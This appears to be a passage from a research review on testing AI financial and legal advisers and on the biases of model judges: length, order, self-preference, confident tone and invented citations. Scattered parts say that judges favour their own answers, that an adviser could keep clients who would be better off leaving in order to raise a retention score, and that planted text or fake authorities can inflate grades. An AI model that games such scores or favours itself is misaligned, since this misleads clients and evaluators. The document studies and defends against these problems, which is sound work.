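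The $5,400 could have come from either of two misreadings. It equals 12 payments of $450 into the fun account, which was money to spend. It is also almost exactly what the person would need to complete an emergency fund of four and a half months' take-home pay. The translation rules measure the fund in months of pay, but GPT-5.2 had written "essential expenses". Even if all of the $44,378 went on essentials, four and a half months would come to $16,642, which this person already has. The rules also apply savings percentages to pay after tax, although the advice was to use gross pay. At 20%, that lowers the amount invested from $13,762 to $12,445.

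Choukhmane and colleagues measured the random part of the translation error by having GPT-5 Mini translate the same advice five times. The median standard deviation in recommended yearly spending was $335, compared with $3,220 when GPT-5.2 also wrote new advice each time. But repeating the translation can't reveal a rule that distorts the advice the same way every time.

They therefore also ran the simulation without the translation step. GPT-5.2 received all the person's financial details and gave the dollar amounts itself. The drop in spending after a job loss was nearly identical, and the portfolios drifted as before. This check was especially important for rebalancing, because the translation rules move existing investments only when the advice clearly calls for it, which could have caused the drift. Some smaller results changed. For example, the share of savings rates that were multiples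 of 10% fell from 31% to 19%. So the translation probably affects the exact figures more than the main findings.

The assumed economy is harder to check. It is based on US stock returns from 1925 to 2006, which averaged 6.4 percentage points a year above a safe return of 2%. Someone who retires into a long period of lower returns would end up with less. The simulation also treats stock returns and job losses as unrelated, but in a recession like the one in 2008, many people lose their jobs just as their investments fall. A simulated worker who loses a job is therefore less likely than a real one to have to sell stocks at a low price.

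Two of the risks in the definition of robustness are partly or wholly missing from the simulation. All amounts are in constant 2025 dollars and safe savings always earn 2% above inflation, so there is no unexpected inflation. Nobody lives past 89, so the simulation can't show whether the money would last to 95. It also leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing advice with theory. But a firm that wanted to test a client's plan would need to add the risks that matter to that client and rerun the simulation with lower returns and with a crash and a job loss in the same year.

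### Changing one fact about the client

Even a robust plan can be unsuitable, meaning that it doesn't fit the client's goals, means or willingness to bear loss. If two clients both call themselves aggressive investors, but one needs the money for a house next year, they shouldn't receive the same portfolio. Researchers can test whether a model's advice accounts for such differences without knowing the ideal portfolio for either client. They change the client details they give the model and check whether the advice changes.

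In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build portfolios from 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients. The clients' ages, incomes, savings and other circumstances varied almost independently. Ross and Lo then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the client facts, which showed how much each fact mattered.

Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Income had little effect, and age and investment timeline were secondary. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", because a decision that should take many facts into account comes to depend on one or two. They measure it by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding up the squares:

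concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If one fact has 80% of the weight and two others have 10% each, the concentration is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. A single fact with all the weight gives 1, and ten equally important facts give 0.10. GPT-4o's allocation to stocks had a concentration of 0.78. The largest GPT-5.4 model used the client's facts more evenly, so the problem may be smaller in newer models.

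A pattern in which income hardly matters is a good reason to look more closely, since a low-income client may be unable to recover from a loss that a richer client would barely notice. It doesn't prove that any particular client received an unsuitable portfolio, because willingness to take risk should have a large influence and the weights depend partly on which clients the researchers invented.

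The study also shows why reading the explanation isn't enough. Ross and Lo had two AI judges compare explanations the models wrote with and without a required web search. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the judges rated the version with search as better tailored to the client in 87% of comparisons. Yet search made different clients' portfolios more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. The two judges agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.44 to 0.58 depending on the model.

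Relying heavily on risk tolerance causes another problem, because people's answers about it are unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they would take. In 2009, 41% chose a different level than they had in 2007. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only the risk answer.

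Across the seven models, the recommended share of stocks changed by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, and by 24 to 35 points among people whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people's attitudes had probably changed during the 2008 financial crisis, but answers given six months apart in a calmer period changed the advice by a similar amount, 11 to 18 points.

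Warning the models that the answers were unreliable reduced the swings but created a new suitability problem. The models recommended an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%, to clients who had said they would take no risk. Asking clients a clarifying question worked much better in a scripted test on 200 of the households. When a client had picked the wrong answer by mistake, asking about it cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed a real change of mind, the models still responded fully. The scripted clients gave perfectly clear replies, which real clients often won't. Still, the result supports giving an adviser credit for asking about a surprising answer before acting on it.

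Some facts about a person should not change the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The female label lowered the recommended share of diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single year. Labels for race had no detectable effect. The gender effect is small, but a judge reading one reply at a time could not find it, because each recommendation looks reasonable by itself.

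These tests can show that advice stays the same when an important fact changes, or changes when an irrelevant one does, but they don't show how much it should change. Bakshi and colleagues make no claim about the right allocation for any household or about whether the swings harm clients. The tests also don't measure robustness. A model could respond sensibly to every fact and still recommend a portfolio that fails in the first long downturn.

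### What a judge can assess by reading

A judge with the client's details and a suitable rubric can still assess parts of a plan from its text. It can check whether the plan states its assumptions about returns, inflation, lifespan and spending, and whether those assumptions fall within a range set by an expert. It can check for overlooked risks, for example when a plan for a family with one salary doesn't mention disability insurance. It can also compare the advice with the client's stated goals and look for breaches of the rules on financial advice.

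Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ShijianBench*, wrote a rubric for the last two of these tasks. Their benchmark tests AI advisers on conversations with simulated Chinese investors. GPT-4o grades each conversation on three qualities:

- **Compliance (0 or 1).** An adviser fails if it guarantees returns, invents facts, pressures the client, asks for passwords or similar details, or urges reckless trades that don't suit the client.
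- **Accuracy (0 to 2).** The advice must match the account data, answer the question and give steps the client can carry out.
- **Personalisation (0 to 2).** For full marks, at least three facts about the client must change the advice, and the adviser must respond to any worries the client expresses.

One compliance violation anywhere in the conversation reduces the other two scores to zero, and a single failed conversation gives the adviser a total of zero on the whole benchmark. Gong and colleagues report agreement of 0.75 to 0.80 between GPT-4o and experts on the three scores, but they measured it on the same conversations they had used to refine the judge's prompt.

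The rubric does little to measure robustness. In one of the sample conversations that earns full marks, a cautious client has 65% of their money invested and wants to hold 60% in cash. The adviser suggests selling over two days until 40% is invested, then cutting to 30% if losses from the peak reach 5% or the market falls two days in a row. The plan gets full marks because it is specific and includes a trigger. But if rises and falls are equally likely each day, two falls in a row will happen after six trading days on average, so the client would probably be selling again within a couple of weeks for no good reason. Testing the rule on past prices would immediately reveal the problem.

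Gong and colleagues also simulated what investors did after receiving the advice, using Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. The table compares the quality of the advisers' text with the investors' results. The results score gives 60% of the weight to higher returns and 40% to smaller losses from the peak, both relative to having no adviser.

| Adviser | Quality of text | Investors' results |
|---|---|---|
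| DeepSeek V4 | 81.0 | 64.1 |
| Fixed rules using the client's profile | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| Fin-R1, a model trained for finance | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| Neutral information only | 15.4 | 61.0 |

DeepSeek V4 wrote by far the best advice, but its clients did about as well as those sent messages by a fixed set of rules. Fin-R1's text scored much higher than neutral information, yet its clients did worse. The clients were AI models calibrated to the overall behaviour of 7,199 real users, and all were tested on the same five years of prices, so the ranking might differ in another market. The benchmark's total score is also a poor measure of suitability, because 20% of it reflects business value to the platform, including how well the adviser retains clients. An adviser could raise that part of the score by keeping clients who would be better off leaving.

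OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a benchmark in which more than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5, based on the experts' grades for quality and accuracy. The announcement doesn't include the tasks or the criteria, so readers can't tell whether the experts considered what would happen to a client who lost a job or retired just before a crash. Even an expert who considered these cases would need a simulation to know how much money would be left.

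No published study appears to have tested whether model judges' ratings of a plan's robustness match those of financial planners. PRBench's finance tasks have expert criteria for written answers, and the spreadsheet and accounting benchmarks described earlier test whether financial work is correct. Neither tests whether a household's plan would survive bad years. Planners' opinions alone would be an incomplete standard, because planners normally use software to answer this question. A researcher could write pairs of plans that read almost identically but differ in one important detail, such as whether the household withdraws 4% or 7% of its savings a year. Planners and model judges would rate each plan without running any calculations, and the researcher would then simulate the plans to check which raters had noticed the ones that fail.

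## Scoring answers one at a time or comparing them in pairs

A lawyer who can't decide whether a memo deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may still easily tell which of two memos is better, and pairwise comparison relies on this. In the main legal study to test both formats, lawyers' choices between pairs matched the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did, but differences in answer length may explain much of that result.

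### From single choices to a ranking

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces pairwise comparison to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to either one. Education researchers later used the method to grade essays, calling it comparative judgment, and found that it could be more reliable than rubrics for complex work and less tiring for graders. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models in the same way.

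The usual way to turn many choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose lawyers prefer memo A to memo B in 9 of 12 comparisons and B to C in 8 of 12, and nobody compares A with C. These strengths fit the choices exactly:

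| Memo | Strength *s* | e^s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 6 |
| B | 0.69 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A beats B with probability 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, and B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, as observed. The model also predicts that A would beat C with probability 6/(6 + 1) = 0.86, although no lawyer compared them. A ranking therefore doesn't require comparing every pair.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to all three would leave every probability the same, so no particular strength means "good enough". The model also rates every memo on a single scale. If lawyers consistently prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity, it gives all three memos the same strength and doesn't show the reasons for those preferences.

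### Two formats, the same legal tasks

Testing which format works better is hard because each defines quality in its own way. If a rubric and a panel of lawyers disagree about two memos, neither can serve as the standard for judging the other. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having Claude Opus 4.6 write answers that were meant to differ in quality.

The study used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection from the legal AI company Harvey, including outlining a reply brief and drafting a checklist for a share purchase. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all of them to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

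The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience, 11 of them from large law firms. On each task, an attorney either scored three answers, one from each level, with Harvey's rubric, or picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the attorneys' judgments, ranked the three levels and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for pairs and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is the intended order and 0 is what chance would produce. This measure is coarse. With three levels and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 on any one task, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The share of tasks on which the pooled judgments put two levels in the intended order is easier to interpret:

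| Intended order | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |

Pooling makes the pairwise choices look more accurate than they are individually. A single choice favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time. On average, 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task, and 17 independent choices that are each right 67% of the time produce the right majority about 93% of the time. A firm that asks one lawyer to compare two memos doesn't get that benefit. When two rubric scores by the same attorney were compared, the higher-level answer came out ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is about 13 percentage points less often than with a single pairwise choice (95% interval 7 to 19). Pooling can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things, because every attorney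 who applies it makes the same mistake.

Comparing pairs was also quicker, with a median of 1.92 minutes per choice against 4.73 minutes per rubric score. The saving shrinks as the number of answers grows, because three answers make three pairs but ten make 45. With six or more answers, comparing every pair at these speeds takes longer than scoring each answer, although a Bradley-Terry ranking can skip many of the pairs.

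### Why the rubrics did so badly

On any one criterion, two answers from different levels earned the same score about three-quarters of the time. When the scores differed, the higher-level answer did only slightly better. Removing the penalties for errors made little difference to the attorneys' rankings.

Those ties may not be mistakes. If an "excellent" memo and an "intermediate" one both find the right clause and explain its effect correctly, a rubric that covers only those points should score them equally. Harvey's lawyers wrote the rubrics for BigLaw Bench and did not design them to detect the differences that Yang and colleagues later created. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% did concern one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might do better. Nagl objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded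 answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are good at detecting.

Eight model judges graded the same material, and all of them did better when comparing answers in pairs. The table shows how often five of them favoured the higher-level answer in each format.

| Judge | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
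| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Penalties made GPT-5.4's rubric scores worse than chance at ranking "excellent" answers above "intermediate" ones. GPT-5.4 gave "excellent" answers the most positive points, an average of 10.3 against 9.4 for "intermediate" ones, but it also took off more, 3.0 points against 1.9. It had to count every occurrence of an error, which gives longer answers more chances to lose points. This scoring rule would be easy to change, and without the penalties the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" rose from 37% to 83%.

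A model can match the intended order without agreeing with attorneys. GPT-5.4's ordering had an average rank correlation with the attorneys' of 0.375 when it compared pairs and 0.200 when it used rubrics. GPT-5.4 mini agreed more closely with them in both formats, at 0.611 with pairs and 0.242 with rubrics.

### How much of the result was length

"Excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A program that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-level answer 99.3% of the time, more often than any judge in the table. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% could therefore reflect good legal judgement, a bias toward long answers or both.

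Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the "excellent" answer in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, making it longer than the "excellent" answer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original attorneys then judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

A simple model separates the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q):

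before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference, and with equal lengths the "excellent" answer would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the preference not explained by length.

Yang and colleagues point out that length may be part of quality in law, where a careful answer covers exceptions and competing readings. The rewritten answers may also have gained useful analysis with the extra words. The model can't separate these possibilities from a simple bias towards length. But 57% isn't far above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved on the original answers, and the reversal test covered only pairwise choices. It's unknown how much of the advantage over rubrics would remain if the answers were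 equally long.

Another objection is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues reply that an attorney with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. They also generated answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs of them, both by direct comparison and with rubrics. It favoured the answer designed to be better on average 58% of the time when comparing and 45% when using rubrics. No attorneys graded these answers.

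With these rubrics and answers, the attorneys' pooled pairwise choices recovered the intended order, but their pooled rubric scores mostly did not. It is still unclear whether pairwise comparison is better at identifying good legal work, because there is little evidence that the "excellent" answers were legally better. The answers and judgments are public, so other researchers can write new rubrics for the same 30 tasks and check whether rubric scores then recover the order as well as pairwise choices do.

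### Law professors choosing between colleagues and models

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used pairwise comparison to test whether AI models could answer law students' questions as well as law professors do. Sixteen US contracts professors supplied questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course textbook, each answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 choices between two unlabelled answers, picking the one they would rather give a student.

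The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. Even the professor who chose AI answers least often did so 56% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers, with rates for individual professors ranging from 1% to 40%.

The study also shows why a Bradley-Terry ranking can differ from a list of win rates. NotebookLM beat or tied every professor in direct comparisons, but the best professor still ranked above it. This is because the ranking also includes NotebookLM's results against Gemini, which it beat only about 40% of the time.

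To test whether style explained the preference, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, including length, readability, structure and confidence of tone. They predicted each choice from the differences in those features alone. Longer answers won more often, while more readable answers and those with more teaching devices, such as questions to the student, won less often. The AI answers still won more often than predicted from style, and the gap was largest where their predicted chance of winning was lowest.

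This makes it unlikely that length alone explains the result, but it doesn't rule out style. The features came from counting words and sentence patterns, so they could miss differences in fluency or organisation. Reversing the lengths, as Yang and colleagues did, is a more direct test. The professors were also told to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research, so the study compares AI answers with professors' quick replies rather than their best work.

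Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because they agreed with each other more than the minimum possible given the AI's win rate. This is a weak test, because professors choosing independently would also exceed that minimum. Two professors who each picked Gemini's answer 76% of the time, independently, would agree on 0.76² + 0.24² = 64% of pairs. Actual agreement was about 65% on hypothetical cases and on questions about doctrine, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77% on policy questions. Only the policy figure is clearly higher than 64%.

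A model judge, Llama 4 Maverick, agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. Salinas and colleagues then used it to rank more models through 42,652 further comparisons. But because the professors usually preferred the AI answers, a judge that always picked the AI answer over the human one would also have agreed with them often. The agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how well the judge can tell which of two good AI answers is better, which is what ranking new models requires.

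An earlier benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used pairs for finance as well as law. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts and personal financial advisers, compared AI work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, and a 2026 conference presentation of *GDPval* reported about 74% for the top model. OpenAI also trained a model to make the comparisons. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human graders.

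### Which format suits which decision

A law firm choosing between two AI models mainly needs to know which one writes better memos. Comparing memos in pairs suits this decision, because the firm can average the judge's choices over many pairs and doesn't need to explain each one. It should still check whether the winning model won just by writing longer memos. The order in which the judge reads things can also affect both formats. A pairwise judge may favour the first answer, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges using rubrics with several score options favour options in particular positions on the list.

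Nagl objects that a bare preference gives no feedback and no reasons tied to a standard. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade. A student who failed and was told only that the examiner preferred 60 other papers would not know which legal issue they missed. A rubric can show, for example, that the answer omitted the notice deadline, and the student can contest that finding.

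Pairwise ranking also makes it hard to keep a pass mark consistent. If an examiner passes the top 70% each year and next year's candidates are stronger, a paper that passed this year could fail next year. An examiner could instead keep a few old papers in the pool, including one exactly at the pass mark, and require new papers to beat that one. Nagl notes that nobody has tested pairwise grading of legal answers that combines fixed papers like these with a reason for each criterion.

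A forced choice can also hide that both answers are unacceptable. If one retirement plan runs out of money when the client is 78 and another when the client is 80, a judge will probably pick the second, but the client shouldn't follow either. Both would fail a requirement that the money last until the client is 95. For work that someone will act on, it makes sense to check the essential requirements first and compare only the answers that meet them.

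### Comparing two answers criterion by criterion

Some methods combine the formats by having the judge compare two answers on one criterion at a time. For example, two lease memos may both mention the 30-day notice deadline and earn the same point on a yes-or-no rubric. A judge asked which memo deals better with the deadline could prefer the one that works out the date and explains the consequences of missing it. This could separate many of the answers that tied in JudgmentBench, and it would give a reason for the preference.

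The best available numbers come from software. *CriterAlign* (2026) had judges predict which of two pieces of AI-written code people would prefer. A single overall comparison was right 60.4% of the time. Scoring each answer separately on a list of criteria and picking the higher total was right at most 55.0% of the time. Comparing the two answers directly on each criterion was right 61.8% of the time, only slightly better than the single overall comparison. Filtering the criteria and adding guidance based on human preferences raised accuracy to 66.3%.

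The methods differ in how they reach an overall result. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), the judge assesses both answers on every criterion, and then a final step turns those assessments into a preference. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the judge compares options on one quality at a time and sees each pair in both orders. The method discards choices that change with the order and fits a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each quality. A memo could then rank first for accuracy and last for clarity, a difference that a single ranking would hide. This method requires many comparisons, about 30 per option for each quality.

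No published study has tested any of these methods on legal answers. The closest is a study of four US law exams. Nagl reports that using the professor's rubric to compare papers in pairs worked about as well as using it to score them, but the judge made one overall choice per pair instead of one per criterion. For a direct test, attorneys could compare the original and length-reversed pairs of JudgmentBench answers one criterion at a time. This would show whether having to say which answer handles each issue better makes them less likely to choose the longer one.

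## Systematic bias and random variation in model judges

The preference for longer answers in JudgmentBench is an example of systematic bias, an error that pushes a judge's scores in the same direction every time. Random variation has no fixed direction, so the same memo might get a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow. Averaging several grades reduces random variation but not bias, so the two need separate tests.

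### Length

The simplest test for length bias is whether the longer of two answers tends to win. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, correlated the difference in length with the verdict for 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On general questions from MT-Bench, every correlation was below 0.011, which is practically zero. They caution that they used only one comparison prompt. As in JudgmentBench, the better answers may also be the longer ones, so the correlation alone can't show whether a judge is biased.

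In a stricter test, the judge must choose between a correct answer and a longer wrong one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 500 school maths problems. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 94.0% of the time and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, but Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B did so only 76.4% of the time. When Gemma reviewed its own verdict for length bias and then decided again, its accuracy rose to 91.6%.

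Rubrics limit how many points extra length can add, because an answer can meet each criterion only once. For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues changed GPT-5's verbosity setting and graded the results against the experts' criteria. Answers that were 32.4% longer gained 1.1 points out of 100, and answers that were 30.7% shorter lost 3.0. On the finance tasks, the changes were +1.8 and −3.1. Some of the added points were probably deserved, so the effect of length alone is even smaller.

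The risk is greater when a judge scores a memo or a plan as a whole, because padding can look like thoroughness. If a retirement plan has three pages on the general benefits of diversification, a judge could miss that it includes no test of a market crash.

### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. To measure this, researchers show it every pair in both orders. Each answer then appears first exactly once, so the first position should win half the time:

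position bias = |share of wins for the first position − 0.5|

Norman and colleagues found position bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model for which one position won about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004 and GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083. The researchers turned off reasoning in models that can reason before answering, so these models might behave differently in normal use.

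A judge's average position bias can be near zero even when many of its verdicts are unstable, because favouring the first answer in some pairs and the second in others cancels out. Claude Opus 4.6 shows almost no position bias by the measure above, yet when Yin and colleagues swapped the answers in 500 other pairs, 12.6% of its verdicts were inconsistent. The share of verdicts that change with the order is therefore a better guide to how far a single comparison can be trusted.

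Order often matters more on difficult questions. GPT-4o mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench but 38% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were more consistent on JudgeBench.

When two retirement plans are similar in quality, the order in which a model judge sees them could decide the result. If a firm always puts its current supplier's memo first, it can't tell whether that memo won because it was better or because it came first. The firm can run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Grading each memo alone against a rubric avoids the problem.

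### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It is hard to measure because a judge may have good reason to rate its own answers highly, or may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with both problems by counting only mistakes. They take the criteria that an answer fails and calculate the share that the judge wrongly marks as met:

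self-preference ratio = (share wrongly passed in its own answers) / (average share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers)

A judge that passes 12% of its own failed outputs and 8% of other models' failed outputs has a self-preference ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Self-preference appeared even when a program could check every criterion. On tests of computer code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, so its ratio compares two small error rates and is less alarming than it looks. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the twelve judges. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria.

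HealthBench is closer to legal and financial grading because experts wrote its criteria and many require judgement. On it, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did. Across all the judges, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. But Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, so it was harder on itself. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for these answers and used the majority vote of five models as the truth, so the figures measure how far a judge departs from other judges. Criteria that subtract points were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria that award them. Legal and financial rubrics subtract points for serious errors, so a judge could overlook a mistake in its own memo that it would penalise in another model's.

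ProfBench (Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compares judges with human experts instead. Experts marked answers by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 against every criterion. For each model, the researchers subtracted the share of criteria the experts marked as met from the share the judge marked as met. The bias index is the highest of the three differences minus the lowest. The table gives the figures in percentage points.

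| Judge | o3's answers | DeepSeek R1's answers | Grok 4's answers | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.3 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

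GPT-4.1 was about 5 points too generous to all three models, so it would rank them fairly. GPT-4.1 nano was far too harsh on o3, a model from its own company. The index therefore measures unequal treatment of any kind, and self-preference is only one cause. Of the three models that wrote the answers, only o3 was most generous to itself when judging.

Wang and colleagues reduce the bias by choosing and configuring the judge. They rank judges by agreement with the experts minus the bias index. More reasoning tended to increase the bias. Of seven OpenAI models tested at several levels of reasoning effort, six had a higher bias index at high effort than at low, often because they graded o3 more generously. High effort did help on criteria about physics, chemistry and style, so the final judge, gpt-oss-120b, uses high effort for those and low effort for everything else, including most finance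 criteria. It equalled the best commercial judge on agreement minus bias, and a full run cost $0.70.

The index of 0.5 probably understates the bias a little, because the researchers chose the mixed setting after seeing results on the same criteria. Each answering model also had only about 1,200 verdicts, and the judge disagreed with the experts on roughly a fifth of them, which gives each difference in the table a standard error of about 1.3 points. Indexes of 0.5 and 1.5 could therefore easily reverse order on new tasks, but the gap between either of them and GPT-4.1 nano's 13.8 is much too large to be noise.

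A law firm choosing between two companies' models shouldn't use either company's model as the only judge, because the judge may favour its own company's answers. The same concern applies to benchmarks. PRBench uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge, and OpenAI models led its 2025 results. Akyürek and colleagues tested the judge on answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the judge's average kappa with the experts can't show whether its mistakes favoured GPT-5.

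### Confident tone and invented authority

To test both biases, Yin and colleagues used 500 short factual questions in each test, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In the test of tone, a model rewrote the incorrect answer with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and made the correct one tentative. In the test of authority, the model added invented studies and institutions to the incorrect answer and left the correct one plain. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer, and how a warning in the prompt about invented authority changed the result.

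| Judge | Confident tone | Invented authority | Invented authority, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Both tests took their questions from the same set, so the difference between the first two columns suggests that the invented sources caused most of the errors in the second column. Gemma did no better than chance.

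The results for tone are reassuring, but they may not carry over to law. The judges could probably have answered many of the questions themselves, and a judge that can't determine whether an email counts as written notice in a particular state has less basis for discounting a confident tone. Careful lawyers also hedge for good reasons. Writing "the tenant will win" may be negligent when the tenant only has an arguable case. In finance, "this plan will last to age 95" sounds better than a range of outcomes but gives the client less information.

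Warning a judge in advance protected against invented authority better than asking it to review its own verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 questions wrong. Self-review corrected 28 of these errors and the warning corrected 62. In its reviews, the judge typically identified the source as fake and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

The warning may work partly for the wrong reason. Only incorrect answers had sources in this test, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. When grading legal memos, such a judge would penalise the citations that a good memo needs. A test for legal work should also include correct answers that cite real cases.

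Some evidence suggests that law is less exposed to citation bias. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fake ones or none. Both kinds of citation made the models' responses less accurate, but the effect was comparatively small for legal claims. However, the study didn't test grading, and GPT-4o accepted nonexistent articles of law when it graded the Polish procurement judgments. Using software to look up each cited case before grading is safer than relying on the model judge to doubt fake ones. It also helps if the criteria name the cases an answer should cite, because an invented case could satisfy a vaguer criterion such as "cites relevant authority".

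### Testing a judge with controlled variants

Most of these figures come from general questions. A firm can test how a judge behaves on the firm's own work by changing one thing in a real answer and grading both versions. Nagl recommends deciding beforehand how much the score may change. Otherwise it is too easy to justify whatever the judge does.

A sound memo on the lease described earlier explains that the tenant had to give notice by 31 May, points out that she wrote on 10 June, and concludes that the renewal is invalid. Suppose the rubric awards 4 of its 10 points for comparing the two dates.

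| Change to the memo | Permitted change in score |
|---|---|
| Add two paragraphs of general background about leases | No rise |
| Reword every sentence but keep each legal point | None |
| Delete the comparison of the two dates | A fall of 4 points |
| Add an invented case in support of the conclusion | No rise |

The deletion is essential to the test because a judge that gave every memo 7 out of 10 would pass the other three checks. It also catches a judge that looks only at the conclusion, since the shortened memo still reaches the right result. For a retirement plan, the equivalent would be to delete the calculation showing that the couple could get through an early market crash but keep the statement that the plan is safe.

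Nagl adds some extreme cases. A blank page, an answer on another topic and a copy of the facts should all score close to zero, and the reference solution should score high. Planted text can raise an answer's score, so the test set should include examples of it too.

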